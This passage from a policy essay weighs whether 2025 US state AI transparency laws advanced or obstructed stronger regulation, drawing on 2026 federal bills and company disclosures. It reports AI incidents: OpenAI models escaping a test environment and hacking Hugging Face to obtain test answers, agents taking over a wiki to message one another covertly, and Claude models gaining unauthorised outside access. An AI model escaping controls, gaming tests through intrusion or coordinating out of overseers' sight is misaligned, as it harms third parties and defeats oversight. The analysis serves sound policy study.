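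*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that the heaviest state proposals failed, while moderate ones that resembled what companies already did became law. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes SB 1047's requirement for a means of full shutdown. An early version of the RAISE Act required outside evaluations, but that requirement met fierce opposition and is missing from the final law. CSIS connects these losses with pressure from the industry and other interested groups. That pressure would produce weak laws whether or not one weak law leads to another.

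New York went a little beyond SB 53, and Illinois then adopted New York's scale of fines and added audits. Enforcement and checking seem to be getting slowly stronger, but the release bar has not returned.

The New York case therefore supports a limited version of the crowding-out argument. Hochul used SB 53 to replace a stronger provision, so SB 53 plainly made the replacement easier. How much New York lost depends on whether she would otherwise have signed that provision, and her opening offer suggests that she wouldn't have.

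### The fear of a federal ceiling

A weak federal law could do more lasting damage than a weak state law, because it could stop every state from passing a stronger one. Federal attempts to override state AI laws began before SB 53. Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) lists three: the ten-year moratorium, which the Senate rejected in summer 2025; a second attempt in the annual defence bill, which also failed; and President Trump's December order, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding.

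The campaign was under way before either transparency law was signed, so the laws can't have caused it, though Semafor reported that the White House saw SB 53 as another reason for it. The campaign also gave halt advocates and incrementalists a common opponent, since halt advocates can want states to stay free to pass AI laws even if they think little of those laws. In May 2025, according to Dickens, PauseAI US organised letters to Congress against the ten-year moratorium.

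Americans for Responsible Innovation made the most careful case against a federal ceiling in its November 2025 paper. It called SB 53 "woefully inadequate" for the country because the law lacked verification, standards, a way to update the rules and emergency powers. The group saw the same text as a stepping stone in California, where legislators can easily amend it, but as an obstacle in Congress, which might not return to the subject for years. It wanted any federal law to let an agency change which developers the law covers, what their frameworks must contain and which incidents they must report. It also wanted the agency to be able to start a formal process for setting standards and hold companies to the result. With these powers, the agency could make the rules stricter without another act of Congress. California's legislature had just removed a smaller power of this kind from SB 53.

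The argument is persuasive, but it was a forecast. Congress began to test it seven months later.

### The June draft

In early June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported that the draft's transparency rules were similar to those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. ArcaMax reported that the draft's main duties had the same $500 million revenue threshold.

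The draft's audit provisions went well beyond the 2025 laws. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license outside auditors and have a budget of $100 million a year. As in Illinois, the auditors would judge whether a company was following its framework, but they would also judge whether its measures were adequate against catastrophic risk. The June text did not require companies to follow the auditors' recommendations, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the bill as introduced would.

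In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, but not laws on deployment. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the clause as focused on laws that specifically regulate model development. Opponents of the clause thought it was much broader. Moore's office said it could affect state rules on copyrighted training data, discrimination and privacy, and Transformer noted that it might cover some child-safety bills.

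Groups that took catastrophic risk seriously disagreed about the trade. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued that passing the bill would start building the federal institutions that AI urgently needs, and that waiting for a friendlier Congress would lose time. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the bill the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but said its preemption made it net-negative as written. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety advocacy group, objected that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the draft and helped organise a letter against the preemption clause from 203 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans.

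The draft partly bears out the November forecast. It combined disclosure rules like California's with a provision that would have stopped the states from going further for three years. Salib had written, about a longer ban, that "Four years is an eternity in the world of AI". But the draft also included stronger audits than any state had passed, which answered the complaint about verification and some of the complaint about standards, and it would have created a federal regulator of sorts. Whether this counts as weak laws crowding out stronger ones depends on how much the states would have done by 2029 and how dangerous AI becomes in the meantime.

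### From the FRONTIER Act to the December proposals

The draft's sponsors and four colleagues introduced its core on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft appeared, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state rules. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

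By early December there were three major proposals, which Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

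| Law or proposal | Outside check on developers | What the checkers would judge | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (2025) | None required | Not applicable | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Yearly audit, from 2028 | Whether the company follows its own framework | None |
| June 2026 federal draft | Regular audits by federally licensed auditors | Compliance, and whether the safeguards are adequate | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
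| December 2026 federal proposals | Government evaluations | Whether a model is dangerous, with power to block it | Leaves stronger state laws in force |

The December proposals count against the fear that Congress would freeze SB 53's terms. A federal law that leaves stronger state laws in place sets a minimum that states could keep adding to. Fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53, which does not block any models, members of Congress were proposing powers to block a model. That is much easier to explain if weak laws help or make no difference than if they obstruct stronger ones.

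There are reasons to discount this. All three are still proposals, and bills usually look strongest before negotiations start. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act both began with a ban on risky releases, and neither governor accepted the ban. The disappearance of preemption is also poor evidence that crowding out was never a danger. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned about a weak federal ceiling and then campaigned against the preemption clause, so the clause may have disappeared partly because campaigners took the danger seriously.

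### State laws or Mythos?

It is harder to tell how much of this the 2025 laws caused. Bullock dates the shift in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its unprecedented hacking abilities. Before then, the White House had spent months dismissing concerns about AI's national security risks, and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

CSIS gives a similar account. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. This led the White House to consider, for the first time under Trump, some form of government review before the release of the most capable models. The order that Trump signed in June made the review voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation also agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, adding to its existing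 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. State disclosure laws play almost no part in either account of why the administration acted.

SB 53 doesn't seem to have given the federal government an early warning either. Dave Kasten, a policy analyst whom Transformer quoted in June, said that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew about it. Under the law, developers send confidential summaries of risks from internal use to California, and these may arrive only every three months.

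The influence of the 2025 laws is clearer in the wording of later bills, although some similarities are misleading. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations appears in SB 53 and several later bills, but it comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, so later drafters could have taken it from there. The revenue threshold is better evidence because it appeared in New York's final text, in Illinois, in a Massachusetts bill and in the June federal draft after California adopted it. CSIS also found that SB 53 was the first of the state bills to count loss of control among its catastrophic risks, and that New York, Illinois and Massachusetts followed.

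The statutes may have had less influence than even these similarities suggest. CSIS attributes the similarities among state, European and voluntary rules to "coevolution", since many of the same companies, academics and advocacy groups worked on all of them. Wisor's work in Illinois is an example. If SB 53 had failed, its supporters would still have had the draft and could have taken it to another state.

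The power to block a model in the December proposals does not come from either 2025 law. It is closer to SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act, the bills that incrementalists gave up in order to pass something, and Mythos explains it much better than SB 53 does. The transparency rules in the June draft, however, closely match specific parts of the state laws. Without SB 53 and the RAISE Act, Congress would probably still have reacted to Mythos, but the drafters would have had no enacted text to start from and no sign that the largest developers could accept one. Having both may have saved them some months, which should matter to anyone who expects dangerous systems within a year or two, even if they think the laws themselves do little.

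## What did the first year of required disclosure show?

Only one of the two transparency laws, SB 53, was in force in 2026, as New York's does not start until January 2027. Incrementalists had said compulsory disclosure would give governments and the public evidence they could use. The halt advocates' arguments implied that disclosure would restrain nobody. By early December, outsiders knew a good deal about how the leading companies handle dangerous models, but much of the most useful information had come from voluntary reports and from the victim of an accident. No company appears to have said publicly that SB 53 made it hold back a model.

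### Anthropic's compliance framework and its dropped promise

Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published on 19 December 2025, covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It sets out capability tiers for judging models against these risks and describes how Anthropic mitigates them, protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic wrote that much of this had evolved from practices it had followed for years, so the document probably changed little inside the company.

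The framework's separation from Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy mattered in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, when the company issued a third version of the policy. That version dropped its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks.

SB 53 did nothing to prevent this. Its rules on changing a framework don't cover voluntary policies, and if they did, they would only have required Anthropic to explain the change. Anthropic had argued in December that the law would stop companies from abandoning commitments "quietly". Anthropic abandoned this one openly, though not because of the law.

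The episode supports the view that disclosure does not restrain developers. It is weaker evidence about SB 53, because Anthropic first made such promises in 2023 and no law had required it to keep them. A halt advocate could reply that this is the problem with relying on companies to write their own limits.

Some of the sharpest criticism of the change came from Encode, a sponsor of SB 53. In October, Encode's Nathan Calvin included the change in a list of Anthropic's failings, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin also called the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the voluntary policy, with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". If Calvin is right, a company can meet SB 53's requirement on internal use by describing its approach without promising anything. Amodei defended both the change and the framework as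 necessary for flexibility.

OpenAI divides its commitments in a similar way. TensorFeed, a small AI news site, reported that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains the parts of its older Preparedness Framework that correspond to legal duties, while the older document goes further. California may therefore be unable to enforce the most ambitious promises at two of the leading companies.

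### The first accusation under SB 53

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for safeguards to prevent such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

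OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that the model had not shown that ability. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It also said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

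Calvin wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

Incrementalists can take some encouragement from this dispute. An outside group compared a written promise with a particular release and made a specific accusation within days. Before 2026, the same accusation could have embarrassed OpenAI but would not have exposed it to a fine for breaking its own framework.

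The dispute also exposed a weakness in letting companies write their own rules. OpenAI wrote the sentence at issue and could interpret it afterwards. A court could reject that interpretation, but only the attorney general can bring the case. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No outcome has become public. As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have announced any fine or court judgment under SB 53.

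### Did OpenAI have to report the July incident?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models, one of them unreleased, with some safeguards switched off. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and data, apparently to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the models were its own.

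*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report this event, though it looks like the kind an incident-reporting law is for. California, New York and Illinois define reportable incidents identically, and because nobody was hurt, only the category for deception by a model could apply. An incident must meet all three elements of that category.

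| Element of the deception category | Why the July incident might meet it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The models bypassed their restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information | They may simply have used every available means, and nothing public shows that they hid it |
| This happened outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour | The test was meant to measure hacking on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company | It happened during a test |
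| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | The models carried out a serious cyberattack without human direction | Most improvements in capability also raise the possible harm, and this incident injured nobody and cost little |

Arnold and Llerena thought the third element was the hardest to satisfy. Their main objection was that officials often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has risen, until they have the details a report is supposed to provide.

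Even a compulsory report might not have helped much, since the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders still needed to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, how OpenAI detected the breach, and how quickly it told those affected. They also noted that while reporting is mostly voluntary, companies have a reason to keep quiet, because those that volunteer information attract more scrutiny.

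It is not publicly known whether OpenAI sent California a report anyway, and the state's yearly summaries won't name companies.

The case counts against SB 53 as a source of evidence, but less clearly against disclosure as a policy. An incrementalist can fairly say that the result was predictable because the legislature had weakened the reporting threshold, as Singer and Phillips-Robins had complained. That defence is also consistent with MIRI's forecast of compromise.

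SB 53's confidential summaries of risk from internal use might have warned officials about such tests. But Arnold and Llerena complained that some state laws restrict what officials may do with this information. A state agency with little authority of its own can't do much with a warning it can't pass to the federal government.

### The European comparison

Arnold and Llerena expected the European Union's AI Act to produce information sooner than most American laws. They pointed to a clause that lets European authorities share that information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, and suggested that the United States make such an agreement.

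In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, made about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. After researchers discovered this, OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported that the company had also filed a report with the European authorities. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

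SB 53 would probably not have required a report unless the agents' behaviour met all the elements of the deception category. The European duty therefore seems to reach further, although a company may file a report out of caution when it isn't sure the law requires one. The Commission's representative said a report must be precise about the measures a company intends to take, which is more than the American state laws require. But he wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent its report. If the company filed only after the researchers' discovery, regulators learned nothing through the law that they couldn't have read in the news.

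### Incidents that nobody had noticed

A reporting duty also depends on companies finding their own incidents. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three incidents. It found them by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth that the first search had missed.

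All four cases happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026, the first month SB 53 was in force, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. It found the missing transcripts while preparing material for voluntary work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts at discovery, so a company that doesn't look for incidents may never have to report them.

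Calvin criticised Anthropic over these incidents too. He cited a letter in which the company told Congress that the incidents were best explained by the configuration error, not by misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. The disclosures had at least given Calvin, an incrementalist, enough information to challenge the company's interpretation.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

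After the July incident, state officials sought information that SB 53 had not given them. Fifteen states jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation. At the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI, and his department announced that it was monitoring the whole AI industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta said that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

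In mid-November, Bonta sued OpenAI. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (LAist, 2026) reported the claim that this lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face breach. The suit alleges that OpenAI made deceptive safety claims and is a public nuisance, according to *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026).

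California could have sued for deception or public nuisance without SB 53, and it is unclear whether the complaint also alleges a breach of the act. If it does, this would be the first known enforcement case under SB 53; otherwise, the state's strongest response to a frontier AI incident will have come from older law. SB 53 could still help indirectly, because requiring a company to put its safety practices in writing makes it easier to show that it misled people about safety.

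A statement from OpenAI in August is some evidence against the halt advocates' doubts about restraint. The company said that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it could put stronger security in place. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, also quoted the company as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

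OpenAI held back some work when a model reached a critical threshold, but it had such thresholds before SB 53. The pause also came about a month after its own models had broken into another company, when it had lawsuits, customers and its reputation to think about. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation seems unlikely to have been the main reason for the pause.

### Could outsiders judge the risk?

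Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was probably the most detailed public account of one company's risks that year. SB 53 did not require the report, which was part of Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and listed changes to that policy since the previous report. Anthropic had published a forerunner, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025, before SB 53 took effect. That report described itself as practice for possible future obligations under the policy.

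SB 53 requires only summaries of a company's risk assessments. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz observed that Anthropic had revealed a lot that it did not have to. Anthropic admitted that, in one instance, agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources had gone unmonitored, and that it had trained directly on misaligned behaviour while producing a model. A company that wanted only to comply with SB 53 could probably have withheld both facts.

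In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

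The doubt about methods limits how much a reader should learn from the report's conclusion. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, which is odds of 1 to 9. The reader expects the company to report "low" 95% of the time if the risk really is low, and 70% of the time if it is high, because the methods often miss the problem. After a report of "low", the odds of high risk are:

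1/9 × (0.7 / 0.95) ≈ 0.082, or a probability of about 8%.

If better methods wrongly reported "low" only 20% of the time, the same conclusion would cut the probability to about 2%. According to METR, Anthropic's report is closer to the first case. Limited capability also provides less reassurance with each new model.

The reviewers had seen Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Based on those examples, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

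Jurkovic and colleagues worked from that internal report alone and called their review "relatively lightweight". The review was the public's best check on the report, but Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions.

METR had much more access for two documents it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from AI systems doing AI research. But it thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. SB 53 requires developers to publish thresholds like these but lets them judge whether their models have crossed them. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report. The update didn't necessarily loosen the threshold,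 but such changes make it harder for outsiders to compare a company's models with its limits over time.

The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), stated that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That may well be true, and someone who fears a race should want some of it kept secret. The public still has to take METR's word for the conclusion, though METR was free to disclose that the redactions existed and to share its overall view of the risk.

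METR had also reviewed Anthropic's earlier report, from February. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. So Anthropic twice published a reassuring conclusion in 2026, and each time qualified outsiders found the argument for it too weak. The working group had hoped for this kind of independent checking when it recommended "trust but verify". But Anthropic chose to allow these reviews, and SB 53 would let it stop doing so.

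Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in an outside assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside their companies, a pilot study that METR ran in February and March 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report*. Their participation is good evidence that incrementalists could ask for compulsory outside assessment and companies would be able to comply. We can infer little from it about what a company would allow if it expected a bad result.

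Halt advocates seem to have used the documents SB 53 requires less than incrementalists did. Among incrementalists, Calvin criticised Anthropic's compliance framework directly. In November, Nate Soares of MIRI, posting as So8res (2026), argued in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that the company does not act sensibly given its own leaders' worldview. He relied heavily on video clips of interviews that no transparency law had required those leaders to give.

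## Did developers and policy groups change their position?

Several incrementalists asked for far more regulation in 2026 than they had in 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic explained his reasons most fully, in essays published in June, September and November. He said it was right to start with disclosure and then move to binding rules. That account fits his June request for compulsory testing, but his later call for slower development was a change of mind. Hardly any of the evidence he gave for either came from the transparency laws.

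### Amodei's argument in June

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei noted that Congress can take several years to act, and thought that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He argued that legislators therefore need to start early, but that if they start too early they know too little. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or might escape human control, but not what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them.

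Rules written at that stage might have created a lot of pointless work and missed the worst dangers. Amodei said Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary policy. He wrote that when a company commits to a fixed list of requirements, items that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. A statute is also harder to rewrite than a company policy. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure, which would show the public the risks as they emerged and help legislators write precise laws later.

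By June 2026 he thought that "the risks are clearly here". He wanted a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation safety regulator. Outside testers would examine every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described these ideas as going far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington.

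The essay gives a second reason for having started with disclosure. Transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough", Amodei wrote, but they had "felt like all that was possible". Uncertainty, the first reason, would justify waiting for evidence even if legislators would have passed stronger rules in 2025, whereas political constraints would justify waiting only until legislators would consider stronger rules. Anthropic had asked for outside verification in 2024 and left it out in 2025, which suggests that politics was a large part of the reason.

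Uncertainty may also have been less of an obstacle than Amodei implied. His own June standard, whether a model presents unacceptable risks, is about as general as SB 1047's unreasonable risk standard. He could fairly reply that in 2024 nobody had good enough tests to apply such a standard.

### From testing to slowing down

Earlier in June, Anthropic had written in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". It was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic said this had not happened yet and might never happen, but it published figures suggesting that it could happen soon. In a standard exercise in making AI training code run faster, a Claude model achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher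 needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

Anthropic set demanding requirements for a pause. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that cheated could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic expected to slow down if other leading developers did and reliable verification confirmed it. It thought a pause by one company would accomplish much less, mainly changing which company was ahead.

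The verification systems that Anthropic offered to help build overlap heavily with what MIRI calls an off switch. MIRI wants governments to use the switch, whereas Anthropic wanted them to have the option. Even so, Anthropic's position went much further than asking companies to publish their safety frameworks.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Someone could sign it without believing that anyone should slow down yet. The letter also reflects the views of individual employees, not their employers, many of which were campaigning on a different issue. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, noted that nearly every major technology company had signed a letter days earlier urging the Trump administration to protect open-source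 AI. Anthropic had not signed that letter.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said he now wanted a slowdown, where before he had wanted the option of one. He wrote in September that two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

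Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. The United States and its allies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei stressed that none of this meant halting training. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed him, while policymakers' reactions were mixed.

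Amodei did not concede that the people who asked for a pause in 2023 had been right. He argued that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and that studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about research, but governments could have used a pause in other ways. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argued in 2026 that the institutions needed to govern transformative AI will take years to build, so society can't wait until the technology arrives to start building them. In June, Amodei had come close to admitting the downside of waiting when he worried that governments' early actions were already at least a year behind.

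### Where did the evidence come from?

Disclosure was supposed to supply the evidence for later laws, but in 2026 Amodei and Anthropic relied mostly on evidence that would have existed without SB 53.

| What they cited | How people learned of it | Part played by the transparency laws |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos's hacking ability | Anthropic's own tests and announcement | Probably none |
| AI speeding up AI research | Public benchmarks, and internal data that Anthropic chose to publish | None apparent |
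| The Hugging Face incident | Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI's statement and an investigation by METR | None known |
| The limits of companies' own reports | Anthropic's experience of writing them | Some, because SB 53 makes part of this reporting compulsory |

The last row comes from an admission in the September essay, which Ball (2026) picked out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. (This is Brittney Ball, who grades companies' documentation, not the former White House adviser Dean Ball.) Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei acknowledged that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He used this to argue for embedded evaluators. Critics of SB 53 had made much the same complaint in 2025, as had Anthropic in 2024, so Amodei may already have believed this rather than learned it from the law's first year.

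Amodei's June position looks mostly like the second step he had planned. He had said that binding rules should follow once the risks were definite, and he now judged that they were. Mythos may not have surprised him much, given Anthropic's earlier forecasts. It probably surprised legislators more, and he noted that many of them had become more willing to act. But his condition was too vague for anyone to check whether Anthropic acted when the risks met it, or acted when the politics allowed and cited the condition afterwards.

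The first step also didn't lead to the second in the way it was supposed to. A company built a model with alarming abilities and told the public about it. Amodei could have written most of the June essay even if disclosure laws had failed completely.

Ball called Amodei's September essay "a real reversal". In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to slow down or stop on its own. In June, Amodei had written of measures stricter than testing and blocking, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". By September, he wanted the whole industry to slow down. He attributed the change to new models and to the Hugging Face incident, an accident that happened after the June essay. It did not come from anything SB 53 required a company to reveal.

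### The leaked bill and the November essay

In October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It was weaker than what Amodei had asked for in June. Stanciuc (2026) described its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. No other agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would have to register with the department, but the companies they evaluated could pay them. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

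In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it arguably made a dangerous release harder to stop than under existing law. He also feared it could prevent stronger regulation later. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told reporters that, without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft had made him "viscerally angry".

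The casualty and damage figures match those in California's SB 53. That law uses them to determine which risks a company has to write about, so a high threshold mainly shortens the document. The draft would have used them to determine when the government could stop a release, so a high threshold would have mattered far more. This is a small piece of evidence for crowding out, because a definition from a disclosure law had become a limit on a much stronger power. But Anthropic's lawyers could have chosen high figures without California's example.

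Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduced a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft turned the company's June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices. He said it did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that some ideas, such as those in the September essay, were too new. Mowshowitz answered that circulating a bill shows what a company is asking for, so Anthropic seemed content with a poor compromise. Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption clause. EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, reported that Amodei acknowledged mistakes on 7 December, saying he had not read the text and his team had gone beyond its task. If so, the draft is good evidence of what his company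 was offering legislators but not of what Amodei believed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for much more. He wanted the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies. He also wanted the government to be able to block risky training, whereas in June he had discussed blocking only deployment. Under his proposal, developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quoted him as saying that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

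That was a considerable change from the October draft. The criticism probably contributed, and the midterm elections may have too, since Democrats were due to control both houses of Congress from January, as Parekh (2026) pointed out in *AI: Pacing 2.0*.

Amodei still called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not make AI safe. This leaves him opposed to the Statement on Superintelligence, because until then he would continue development, though more slowly.

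### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

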